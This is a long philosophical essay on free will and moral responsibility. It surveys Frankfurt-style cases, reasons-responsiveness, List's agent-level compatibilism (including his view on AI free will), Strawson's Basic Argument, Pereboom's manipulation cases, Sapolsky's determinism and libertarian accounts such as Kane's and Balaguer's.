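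Suppose Black wants Jones to steal a car (Frankfurt doesn't specify the act). Black would rather not reveal himself, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He knows that Jones's face always twitches just before he decides against such an act, and never before he decides in favour. If Black sees the twitch, he will use hypnosis or manipulate Jones's brain to make him decide to steal the car and do it. But Jones's face doesn't twitch. He decides for his own reasons to steal the car, does so, and never learns that Black was there.

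Jones couldn't have avoided stealing the car. Yet he seems just as much to blame as he would have been if Black had stayed at home, since everything happened as it would have without Black. If both judgments are right, the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided is false. Black's plan can include whatever a reader thinks would remove Jones's ability to do otherwise.

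If the principle of alternative possibilities is false, the consequence argument is much less of a threat to moral responsibility. But as Fischer pointed out in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that the principle is false and still think that determinism rules out responsibility for some other reason.

The course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describe the objection that Jones did have a very small alternative, since he could have produced the sign that would have brought Black in. Frankfurt's defenders answer that this alternative is too slight to matter. An involuntary twitch isn't something Jones could have done *in order to* avoid blame, and it's hard to see how the mere possibility of a twitch could make him responsible for a theft.

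### The dilemma

A more serious objection is that the absence of a twitch may not guarantee that Jones will steal the car. Robert Kane, David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Keith Wyma all developed versions of this objection, as Cohen explains in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*. If determinism is true, the absence of a twitch can guarantee the theft, but then no incompatibilist about responsibility will agree that Jones is to blame, and assuming that he is begs the question. If Jones's choice is undetermined in the way libertarians want, no earlier sign can guarantee it. Jones might still have decided against the theft after Black relaxed, so he could have done otherwise.

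Some replies accept that the choice is undetermined and try to do without the sign. In a case from Alfred Mele and David Robb, Black starts a process in a man's brain that will make him decide to steal a car at a certain moment, unless he decides on his own to steal it at that moment. The man's undetermined deliberation runs alongside this process, and he does decide on his own. Black never has to predict what the man will decide. But the process may not be able to rule out every other decision without interfering with the man's deliberation.

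Derk Pereboom's case is harder to dismiss. In it, Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving those reasons more attention than he is giving them now. Even then, he might still claim it. A neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that will make him claim the deduction if his attention reaches that level. It never does, so the device never acts, and Joe claims the deduction on his own. The device responds to something that must happen before Joe can decide against cheating, but that doesn't guarantee he will.

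Joe could have paid more attention, but he had no idea that doing so would have freed him from blame. Pereboom thinks this alternative therefore can't explain why Joe is to blame for cheating. A defender of the principle can reply that Joe is really to blame for not thinking harder, which he could have done. This reply preserves the principle, but it implies that Joe isn't directly to blame for deciding to cheat, which is what most people would blame him for.

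Fischer tries to answer the dilemma while assuming determinism, using a version in which a chip in Jones's brain will make him vote for Obama if he shows any sign of voting for someone else. Cohen sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Leave it open whether determinism alone removes Jones's alternatives.
2. Determinism and Black's device *together* certainly remove them.
3. The device did nothing, so the fact that they together remove his alternatives is irrelevant to whether he is responsible.
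4. So if Jones isn't responsible, that isn't simply because he couldn't have chosen otherwise.
5. So if determinism rules out responsibility, it doesn't do so by removing alternatives.

Cohen objects that Fischer confuses entailing something with explaining it. Any fact about the Beatles entails that 2 + 2 = 4, but doesn't explain it. Suppose the incompatibilist is right that determinism alone removes Jones's alternatives. Then determinism plus the fact that a woman called Lisa is giving a lecture across town also entails that he has none. Lisa is irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible, but nobody would conclude that his lack of alternatives is irrelevant too. An incompatibilist can likewise accept that Black is irrelevant without concluding that Jones's lack of alternatives is. Cohen's objection seems right, so Fischer's argument shouldn't persuade a convinced incompatibilist, though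 it may still persuade someone who doubts that determinism alone removes alternatives.

Some compatibilists reject Frankfurt's strategy altogether. Vihvelin writes in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change the minds of people who start from the commonsense principle. Dispositionalists have a reason to agree with her, because Jones keeps all the dispositions that make up his ability to leave the car alone while Black does nothing, just as the glass stays fragile while the sorcerer does nothing.

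### Wanting the will one has

Philosophers who accept Frankfurt's conclusion need to explain responsibility without appealing to alternatives. His own account is in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving for a drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a "second-order volition" if it is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. Someone with no second-order volitions is a "wanton", who may reason well about how to get what he wants but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

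Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it, struggles against it and always loses. His will isn't free, and he can truthfully say he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict doesn't care which desire moves him, so his will isn't free either. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would do whatever he could to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, since he would act on the craving whatever he wanted, but Frankfurt says he still takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it. He takes it because he is addicted, but also because he wants the craving to move him.

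This account improves on Hobbes's. The unwilling addict acts on one of his desires, and nothing outside him gets in the way, but he clearly isn't free. Someone is in the same position if a hypnotist gives them an irresistible urge to steal and the urge horrifies them.

If the hypnotist also plants a second-order volition, the victim will welcome the urge and steal freely by Frankfurt's standard. Frankfurt accepts such consequences. He says that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, that person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flip two switches at once may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. Watson thinks the account doesn't deal adequately with brainwashing, and gives the example of the citizens of *Brave New World*, who might have second-order volitions that work perfectly.

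Watson's more fundamental objection is that second-order desires are just more desires, and it isn't clear why they should represent the person's own point of view. Someone could be as indifferent to which second-order desire prevails as the wanton is to which of his cravings does. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire, so that no further question about higher-order desires arises. But then the commitment is what makes the desire his own, and the levels of desire don't explain the commitment. Watson prefers to distinguish what people want from what they value.

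### Responding to reasons

In their 1998 book on responsibility and control, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that led to a person's action responds to reasons. They give the example of a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, but if she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have steered right for her. She guides the car to the right but can't make it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza call her control over the car "guidance control" and think it is all the control responsibility requires.

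Their account has two conditions. The process that leads to the action must be the agent's own, which they explain in terms of how the person came to see themselves as an agent and a fair target for praise and blame. The process must also respond to reasons. This requires the agent to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the same process operates, there is enough reason to act differently, and the agent does so for that reason.

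Jones passes. To test his responsiveness, we hold fixed the process that actually led to the theft, his ordinary deliberation, and ask what it would have produced if he had faced other reasons, such as a police car parked outside. Black's intervention would have been a different process, so it doesn't count. Determinism doesn't prevent Jones from passing either, because these other situations can have different pasts. Fischer calls the resulting view semicompatibilism. It holds that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, whether or not determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise.

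This account differs from Frankfurt's in how it treats addicts. If a craving is irresistible, no reason would stop the addict from acting on it, so he isn't responsible for doing so even if he welcomes the craving. The willing addict could be responsible only if he was moved partly by his own deliberation, and that deliberation responded to reasons.

Most real cravings are less absolute, and requiring only that the person would react to a reason in one possible situation then looks too weak. Mele imagines a man with such severe agoraphobia that he wouldn't leave his house for his daughter's wedding, but would leave if it were on fire. He reacts to one reason, so he seems to count as responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza reply that a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. That is a surprising claim about phobias, and it sounds more like one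 for psychologists to test than one that follows from the meaning of "responsible".

Compatibilists who think freedom requires responsiveness to reasons can easily explain why a hypnotised thief is not free if he would steal whatever reasons he had not to. If the hypnotist instead gives him a new way of deliberating that does respond to reasons, they have to rely on the condition that the process be his own. Hard incompatibilists have questioned whether that condition can exclude every kind of manipulation.

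### List's open alternatives

Some compatibilists think it concedes too much to drop the requirement that a free agent have alternatives. Daniel Dennett argues against the requirement by citing Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" and was clearly taking responsibility. Christian List replies that Luther *could* have recanted, but only by betraying his values. List therefore keeps the requirement, but he rejects the conditional and dispositional readings of it and holds that it must really be possible for the agent to do something else.

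List gives three conditions that he takes to be necessary and jointly sufficient for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** the agent acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** the agent has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** the agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not act, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it still would.

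In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies the same conditions to AI systems and concludes that a system could have free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent making choices. A thermostat or a chess computer doesn't qualify, because a simpler mechanical explanation works just as well. His definition therefore allows for free will without consciousness or moral understanding.

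To reconcile alternative possibilities with determinism, List distinguishes the exact physical state of the world from the agent-level state, which is the state of an agent and her surroundings as described in psychology. Many physical states can realise the same agent-level state. Suppose three physical states, m1, m2 and m3, all realise the agent-level state in which Allison is on the sofa and undecided at 6:00, and their histories also match at the agent level.

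| Physical state at 6:00 | Agent-level state at 6:00 | Physical state at 6:01 | What Allison does at 6:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 (actual) | On the sofa, undecided | n1 | Stays in |
| m2 | On the sofa, undecided | n2 | Stays in |
| m3 | On the sofa, undecided | n3 | Gets the lead |

Each physical state has exactly one successor, so the physical level is deterministic. But the agent-level state of being on the sofa and undecided can lead to either action. List calls an action possible for an agent if it occurs in some agent-level history that matches the actual one up to that time. Getting the lead was therefore possible for Allison at 6:00, although it was not physically possible given m1.

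An obvious objection is that Allison was in state m1, which leads only to the sofa. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) compares her to someone playing a video game. Two outcomes seem open to the player, but the state of the underlying code leads to only one. A player who learned this would rightly conclude that the other outcome was never a real alternative. On this objection, more than one option is open at the agent level only because a coarse description leaves out so much detail.

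List can fairly reply that the openness isn't just ignorance. Even someone who knew Allison was in m1 would have to agree that her being undecided didn't by itself settle what she would do. But the same is true of anything we describe coarsely. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit and shows a red light if an atom gets through and a green one if it doesn't. At the level of the lights, either colour can come on. But once we know that a particular atom's path will take it through the slit, it seems wrong to say the green light could come on this time.

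List argues that the agent's level is the right one for questions about freedom because economics, psychology and everyday explanation all treat people as choosing among options, and we should believe in whatever our best theories require. He adds that when a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, the judge means given the murderer's capacities as an agent, not given the position of every particle.

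This argument is better than the diagram, but it doesn't avoid the old dispute. *No Easy Compatibilism* points out that if the whole physical past and the laws are held fixed, Allison has only one future at every level, because her agent-level state depends on her physical state. To give her more than one, List has to let the past or the laws vary, as other compatibilists do. Wright adds that explaining what people do is different from justifying how we treat them. An anthropologist's theory of an ancient religion can explain its rituals without showing that anyone should have performed them, and a theory that explains choices may likewise leave open whether anyone deserves blame for them.

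List's view leaves more to science than most compatibilist accounts do. He accepts that free will in his sense would be threatened if psychology were deterministic, so that a person's agent-level state allowed only one action. He thinks this is unlikely, because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in how people behave. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that List's own assumptions already lead to this problem. In the model, determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

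## Hard determinism and the demand to be the source of one's actions

Compatibilists think people can act freely even if they had no say in becoming the sort of people they are. Hard determinists, and the sceptics who have largely replaced them, think a person is responsible for what she does only if she is also its source in some deeper sense.

Baron d'Holbach, a philosopher of the French Enlightenment, published a famous defence of hard determinism in 1770. In a passage that Vihvelin quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares a person to a swimmer in a strong current. The swimmer thinks he is free because he is sometimes happy to go where the current takes him, but he would end up there anyway. Because the swimmer's efforts make no difference, the comparison illustrates fatalism better than determinism. A hard determinist has to explain why someone isn't responsible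 for staying on the sofa even though her own decision led to it.

Philosophers used to assume that determinism was the working hypothesis of science, so that rejecting one meant rejecting the other. Vihvelin considers this assumption outdated. Whether quantum physics refutes determinism is still controversial, but philosophers now generally agree that human behaviour could fall under natural laws even if determinism were false. An argument against free will that needed determinism as a premise could therefore fail because of a discovery about particles. Most later sceptics avoid this risk by arguing that chance wouldn't help either, since people have no more control over random events in their brains than over determined ones. (Libertarians disagree.)

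### What sceptics deny and what they keep

Sceptics today usually deny only that people deserve blame or praise in the basic sense. They can still blame people for other reasons. If Allison doesn't walk the dog, her flatmate could tell her off so that she does it next time, without thinking that she deserves to feel bad. Sceptics often compare detaining dangerous criminals to quarantining people with a serious infectious disease. They argue that the state may confine both to protect everyone else, but shouldn't treat either more harshly than protection requires.

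According to Caruso's *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom thinks people could give up basic desert and still deliberate rationally, have a workable morality and find meaning in life. But some moral language would have to change. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom accepts that if determinism leaves people unable to do otherwise, it is unfair and mistaken to tell someone that he ought not to have done what he did, because this implies he could have refrained.

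Pereboom keeps a weaker sense of "ought", used to recommend rather than demand. For example, it can make sense to tell a man who can't control his abusive behaviour that he ought not to behave that way in future, if he may become able to stop and hearing this may help. Nelkin asks whether friendship could survive without the stronger kind of obligation, since friends seem to have obligations to help each other. Pereboom answers that something other than obligation could serve nearly the same purpose.

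### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets out what he calls the Basic Argument, which doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. Applied to Allison, it goes roughly as follows:

1. When Allison acts for a reason, she does what she does because of how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
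3. To be ultimately responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could make that choice only on the basis of preferences and values she already had.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those preferences and values too, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

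Suppose Allison stays in because she cares a lot about comfort. She deliberately came to care about it last year, after deciding that she was too hard on herself. She made that decision because of what she cared about then. If she chose those concerns too, she must have had some reason for choosing them, and if we keep tracing her reasons back, we eventually reach her heredity and early experience, which she didn't choose.

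Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that whether they try, how they try and how well they succeed all depend on how they already are. Random events might also have shaped Allison's character, but she isn't responsible for those either.

Strawson argues that even if Allison has a self that stands apart from her character, considers her desires and decides between them, this self must also decide as it does because of how it is, unless its decision is partly random. The same question then arises about how the self came to be that way.

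Strawson uses "ultimate" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible that some people could justly suffer forever in hell, an idea people can understand without believing in hell. His later paper *The Bounds of Freedom* defines it less dramatically, in terms close to basic desert: people have this responsibility if and only if it can be fair to punish or reward them without any practical justification, such as deterrence.

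Strawson's students apparently find the argument convincing, since only two had rejected it in fifteen years. But Strawson doesn't expect it to change how choices feel. If you are outside a shop, about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake, and you notice someone collecting for charity on the steps, it seems entirely up to you what to do next. He thinks it would still seem that way if you had just accepted his argument.

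### Must people be responsible for who they are?

Strawson thinks that anyone who rejects the argument has to reject the claim that responsibility for an action requires responsibility for the character behind it. Compatibilists reject that claim. On their accounts, Allison can be responsible if she acts for her own reasons and without compulsion, wherever those reasons came from. Strawson agrees that people have this kind of responsibility, but he thinks it can't make punishment just. He considers punishing people for their actions no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour.

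Unlike hair colour, what people do can change in response to reasons. Strawson would reply that people are just lucky or unlucky in how they respond to reasons. But this reply helps only if such luck rules out desert, which is what he needs to show.

Strawson's main evidence that responsibility requires having made oneself is that people find the requirement natural. Kant held that a man is responsible for being good or evil only if he made himself so, and Sartre wrote that each man chooses his personality. John Patten, a British education minister, thought it self-evident that children choose as they grow up whether to be good or bad. Strawson suspects that such people start out certain that they are responsible, realise that this would require them to have made themselves, and conclude that they must have done so.

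Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that ordinary moral intuitions about luck conflict. He imagines two citizens who would both freely help a beggar if they had been brought up well. Only one had a good upbringing, and only that one helps. People tend to give the helper more credit, even though the difference between the two is a matter of luck. They also tend to think that nobody should get credit for luck. Strawson's requirement fits the second intuition but conflicts with the first, so Strawson can't defend it just by appealing to common sense.

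Hartman also argues that the common-sense view of responsibility doesn't require anything as demanding as self-creation. Even someone with an infinite past wouldn't meet Strawson's standard, because her responsibility would have to start with some action, and she would already have to be responsible for herself to perform it. Hartman thinks people arrive at this standard by overextending the plausible principle that people are responsible only for what is within their control. It doesn't follow from this principle that nothing outside their control can affect what they are responsible for. If it did, Allison could be responsible for staying in only if she also controlled whether a meteorite destroyed the earth first.

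Strawson doesn't need a principle that strong, as Hartman acknowledges, because the Basic Argument requires control only over the mental features that explain the action. Hartman proposes instead that responsibility emerges gradually. Children become able to understand and act on moral reasons without having chosen to, and at that point they are slightly responsible for what they do. Their actions then help shape their characters, which makes them more responsible for later actions.

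This is a believable account of how we come to treat children as responsible, but it doesn't really answer Strawson's question about the first of these actions, which come from a character the child had no part in making. Hartman makes a more telling point about where the intuition behind the question comes from. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and later has people tortured on a whim. Many people think JoJo's upbringing at least partly excuses him. But it excuses him because it damaged his ability to see what is wrong with torture. A good upbringing is just as much a matter of luck, but it gives people that ability. So it is a mistake to infer from cases like JoJo's that every unchosen influence on character is an excuse.

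None of this refutes the requirement, but it means Strawson needs a further argument for it. When he considers an opponent who insists that punishment can be entirely just without ultimate responsibility, he says only that he disagrees and that "we may have reached the end of argument."

### Professor Plum

Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion without requiring anyone to create themselves. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. In each, factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does, but he meets all the usual compatibilist conditions. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, the desire isn't irresistible, and his reasoning would have led him to act differently in some situations where he had different reasons. He is often selfish, but he sometimes does what is right when he has less to gain by doing wrong.

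- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by radio. In the original version, which Demetriou (2012) quotes in *Free Will Fundamentals*, they produce his every state from moment to moment.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason in a way that leads to the murder.
- **Case 3:** Plum's community trained him to reason in this way while he was growing up.
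- **Case 4:** Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and came to reason in this way without anyone's intending it.

Cohen, in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Plum isn't to blame in Case 1.
2. No difference between the four cases is relevant to whether he is responsible.
3. So he isn't to blame in Case 4 either.
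4. So compatibilism is false.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation of Plum's innocence in all four cases is that factors beyond his control determined his decision. He aims the argument at people who aren't much troubled by determinism in the abstract. They are supposed to notice a problem when neuroscientists determine Plum's decision, and then realise that the problem remains without the neuroscientists.

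Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses only one unusual case. The goddess Diana creates a zygote in a deterministic world, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will perform a certain action thirty years later. If Ernie isn't responsible for that action, it is hard to see why anyone else in a deterministic world would be responsible for what they do.

### Is Plum different from everyone else?

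One way to answer Pereboom is to find something that excuses Plum in at least one of the cases but doesn't excuse ordinary people. Demetriou (who now publishes as Mickelson) does this for the original Case 1. She points out that the neuroscientists are supposed to produce Plum's every state while Plum also regulates his own behaviour. If Plum is really in control, there is no reason to excuse him. If the neuroscientists are in control, Plum lacks the self-regulation that compatibilists already require for responsibility.

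Pereboom has since changed the case. In the newer version, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts considering whether to kill White. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know he will then decide to kill him. Pereboom compares this to the effects of a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people judge or behave worse without stopping them from being agents. The neuroscientists induce exactly 15 units of selfishness, the least that will work. If Plum had just had an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so with only 15 he would have let White live.

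These changes make Plum more like an ordinary agent, but also make his innocence less obvious. If a pay rise would have prevented the murder, he seems rather like many ordinary murderers. Pereboom expects that some readers' intuitions will waver, and reminds them that the neuroscientists calculated correctly that 15 units would guarantee the murder. But compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether such a guarantee excuses anyone.

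Some compatibilists still think the manipulation makes a difference. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that what results from direct manipulation isn't an exercise of the victim's agency, whereas ordinary deterministic causes leave agency intact. William Lycan suggests that Plum is innocent because other people intentionally determined what he would do.

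Lycan's suggestion has trouble with a case that De Marco and Cyr describe in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Natalie is a kind woman until a freak electromagnetic storm completely changes her values overnight. She then decides to kill her neighbour and does so. She seems no more responsible than if scientists had changed her values, even though nobody intended the change. A compatibilist could say that Natalie is innocent because the storm bypassed her ability to decide what to value. But Diana didn't bypass any ability of Ernie's, because she did all her work before he was born. Opponents of compatibilism can generally answer each proposed difference with a new case that lacks it.

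### Is Plum responsible after all?

The other way to answer Pereboom is to say that Plum is to blame even in Case 1. Frankfurt is committed to blaming the agent in nearly all such cases, because he thinks the origin of a person's desires does not affect how freely that person acts.

Michael McKenna makes this easier to accept by taking the cases in reverse order. An open-minded person who considers Case 4 first has no decisive reason to think that Plum isn't responsible, since whether determinism excuses people is the question at issue. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, that person should be equally undecided about Case 1. McKenna also suggests that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary life and may not be reliable about remote-controlled brains. People sometimes change radically in ways they didn't foresee or control, for example after becoming parents or converting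 to a religion, and we still hold them responsible.

McKenna's reply blocks the argument, but it doesn't show that Plum is responsible. Pereboom more or less accepts this. He writes that the argument is "not rationally coercive" and that he can't call compatibilists irrational if their intuitions about the cases differ from his.

There is also some doubt about whether determinism is what excuses Plum. De Marco and Cyr discuss Paru, a kind woman who dislikes her twin neighbours. Scientists replace her values with a murderer's. The past and the laws of nature leave open until the last moment whether she will decide to kill one twin, decide to kill the other, or faint. She decides to kill the first. She doesn't seem responsible, even though nothing determined her decision. Compatibilists can take this to show that manipulation, not determinism, removes her responsibility, while hard incompatibilists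 can take it to show that this sort of indeterminism doesn't help, as they already believed. Either way, Pereboom can't just assume that determinism best explains why people excuse victims of manipulation.

### Sapolsky and the causes of behaviour

The best-known recent case against free will is *Determined* (2023), in which the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that people never have free will because everything about them results from biology and surroundings that they didn't control. Fischer notes in his review that much of the book summarises research in neuroscience and other fields.

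*In defense of our lives as biological machines* (Sapolsky, 2025) restates the argument by asking why someone orders chocolate ice cream. Perhaps she smelled chocolate thirty seconds earlier. Stress hormones from a miserable day may have made her unwilling to risk a new flavour. Her experiences over the years have changed the structure of her brain, and earlier causes include her childhood, her genes, and the culture her ancestors passed down. Sapolsky agrees that she is free to order what she wants, but he doesn't think she freely became someone who wants it.

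Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist who defends free will, asks whether all this determines what people do or only influences it. He points out that no brain could come with a ready-made response to every possible situation. Sapolsky answers that brains don't need one for each situation, because animals sort situations into categories, and their history explains which categories they use. This dispute is at least partly empirical. Sapolsky could be clearer about determinism, though. He says chaos keeps several futures open at any moment, but a chaotic system can still be deterministic.

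Philosophers have mostly criticised a different part of the argument, Sapolsky's definition of free will. The Conversation article *A Stanford professor says science shows free will doesn't exist* endorses Fischer's complaint that Sapolsky never argues for this definition. Sapolsky defines free will as incompatible with determinism, assumes that determinism removes responsibility, and spends much of the book showing that behaviour is determined. A forum post, *Robert Sapolsky is simply not talking about compatibilism*, compares his book to one called *Taking Down Vegetarianism* that is full of evidence that animals suffer.

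Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, says that a person is "Sapolsky-free" if she makes at least some decisions in which no event in the history of the universe influenced which option she chose. He agrees that nobody is free in this sense, but thinks that nobody sensible ever thought otherwise. You can say without contradiction that your mother's advice influenced your decision and that you made it of your own free will. It also isn't clear why anyone would want to make decisions that nothing they had learned could influence.

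Sapolsky replies that he is concerned only with the parts of history that made someone who they are. This makes his view more reasonable, but compatibilists don't think responsibility requires people to be free of that history either. His main answer is that the freedom to act on one's desires is the wrong thing to consider when judging people's lives. That is a claim about what makes judgement fair, which evidence about hormones cannot establish.

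Sapolsky does argue from the history of medicine. People once blamed schizophrenia on bad mothers and dyslexia on laziness, and stopped when they learned more about the biology. He expects this to continue as scientists find more causes, and he is probably right that some people we now blame will turn out to have an excuse. But the reason a child with dyslexia isn't lazy is that something specific makes reading hard for her, not merely that her behaviour has causes. Like the inference from JoJo to everyone else, Sapolsky's argument treats every cause as an impairment.

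### Which premises are factual

Sapolsky's claims about what shapes people are factual, and his critics can accept most of them. Strawson's claim that people act as they do because of how they are is so general that it hardly needs support from research. His regress follows logically once we grant his premise about what responsibility requires. Pereboom stipulates the facts about Plum, so no experiment could show that they are wrong. Whether our world resembles Case 4 is a factual question, but Pereboom thinks we would lack basic desert even if it didn't, provided the only indeterminism was the kind physics describes.

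These arguments depend on claims about what responsibility requires. Strawson says that people must be responsible for the characters they act from, and Pereboom says that factors beyond their control must not determine what they decide. Strawson's requirement could be made true by definition if "ultimately responsible" were used to mean "responsible for oneself all the way back". Many compatibilists would then readily agree that nobody is ultimately responsible, but would still blame people.

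Strawson goes further and claims that punishment can't be truly just without ultimate responsibility. Two people could agree about everything that happened in Plum's brain, and use all their words in the same way, and still have a moral disagreement about whether he deserves to suffer for killing White.

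## Libertarian accounts and the place of chance in a choice

Libertarians think freedom requires indeterminism, so they have to say what kind it requires and where it has to occur. They also have to explain why an undetermined choice isn't just something that happens to a person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sorts libertarian accounts into three families:

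- **Event-causal accounts:** Events in a person's mind, such as noticing a reason, cause her choice without guaranteeing it.
- **Agent-causal accounts:** The person herself causes the choice, and nothing determines that she will. Her causing it doesn't just consist in events inside her causing it.
- **Non-causal accounts:** A free choice needs no cause, and on some versions it can't have one.

The simplest event-causal account adds chance to a compatibilist account. The person still acts for her own reasons and without compulsion, but until she chooses, there is a real chance that she will choose differently. Libertarians think this chance gives her the ability to do otherwise that determinism would take away.

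### The replay argument

Van Inwagen, a libertarian himself, came up with the best-known version of the worry about chance. In his example, which Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) quotes at length, Alice is deciding whether to lie, and the past and the laws of nature leave both options open. She lies. God then returns the universe to exactly its state just before she decided and lets it run forward again, about a thousand times. Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Anyone watching would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. But she made her original decision in the same circumstances, so that seems to have been a matter of chance too.

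Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, breaks the argument into steps, which go roughly like this:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle at some fixed number as the replays continue.
2. If it would settle in this way, there was a definite objective probability that she would lie the first time.
3. An act with a definite objective probability beforehand isn't free.
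4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it isn't free.

Most critics reject step 3. A probability of about one half means that nothing before the choice guaranteed a lie, which is what libertarians wanted. It doesn't mean that something other than Alice decided. But if a device in her head had picked one of the options at random, the replays might have come out the same, and nobody would say that she controlled the result. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes like this.

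It is hard to see what result would satisfy someone convinced by the replay argument. Campbell (2010), in *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem*, points out that if a person made the same choice in all of a hundred replays, we would suspect compulsion. Van Inwagen still thinks that free will undeniably exists, though he considers it a mystery how it could.

Compatibilists may have to answer the argument too, because if Alice's choice turns out to be undetermined, they need to explain how she controlled it. McKenna (2025) argues that the usual compatibilist resources, such as responsiveness to reasons, aren't enough to explain that.

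### Kane's competing efforts

Robert Kane's is the most widely discussed event-causal account, although Kane now rejects that label. He thinks only some choices have to be undetermined. A person can be ultimately responsible for a choice that her character determined, as long as her character came partly from earlier free, undetermined choices, which Kane calls self-forming actions. These are supposed to stop the kind of regress that Strawson's Basic Argument relies on.

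Self-forming actions typically happen when people are in conflict with themselves. Suppose Alice believes she ought to tell the truth, but a lie would be convenient. She tries to resist the temptation, and her effort has no exact strength, much as a particle may have no exact position and momentum. That leaves it open whether she will lie.

Kane has argued that indeterminacy makes an exact replay impossible. If Alice's effort has no exact strength, it makes no sense to say that she makes exactly the same effort in two replays. But the replays could still be as similar as indeterminacy allows, and the difference between her lying in one and telling the truth in the other would look just as much like luck.

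His other reply compares Alice to a man who tries to smash a glass tabletop. Even if it was undetermined whether the glass would break, he may well be responsible for breaking it, because he succeeded in doing what he was trying to do. Alice also succeeds in this way if she tells the truth. To cover the case where she lies, Kane later proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one toward each choice, so that she succeeds in one of them whichever she chooses.

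It would be strange, and probably irrational, to try to make two incompatible choices at the same time. A deeper problem is that Kane has to say what makes Alice's efforts free, because the man is responsible for the broken table only if he was free in trying to break it. Kane answers that Alice's earlier free choices shaped her efforts, but this can't be true of the first efforts she ever made.

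Mele suggests, much as Hartman does in reply to Strawson, that people need only a little responsibility for their earliest choices. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy surely deserves some credit, even if there was a chance he would snatch it. This is plausible, but a compatibilist would give him the same credit if there had been no such chance. The example suggests that people can be responsible for a choice that involves chance, but it doesn't suggest that the chance helps make them responsible.

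Some libertarians place the indeterminism before the decision. On an account Mele developed, chance affects which considerations come to mind while someone deliberates, and her conclusion may then determine her decision. This avoids chance at the moment of decision, but the decision may then follow entirely from events that weren't up to her, which is what incompatibilists usually object to. McCall and Lowe object that the replay argument places all the indeterminism in a single event, Alice's act of choosing, when it belongs in the whole process of making up her mind. Neil Levy replies in *Bad luck once again* that only chance would then explain the choice itself.

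### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer's account doesn't require competing efforts. Balaguer (2012), in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, defines a torn decision as one in which a person has reasons for more than one option, feels torn about which is best, and decides while still torn. He thinks people make several a day, such as whether to have eggs or cereal for breakfast. The reasons for each option have to be different, so a donkey choosing between two identical piles of hay isn't making a torn decision.

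Since this definition is about how decisions feel, we already know that people make torn decisions. Whether they are undetermined in the right way is a further question. Balaguer calls a torn decision "wholly undetermined at the moment of choice" if it meets two conditions:

- Given the complete state of the world and all the laws of nature, the tied options have roughly equal objective probabilities, matching how evenly balanced the person's reasons seem to her.
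- Nothing else has a significant causal influence on which option she chooses.

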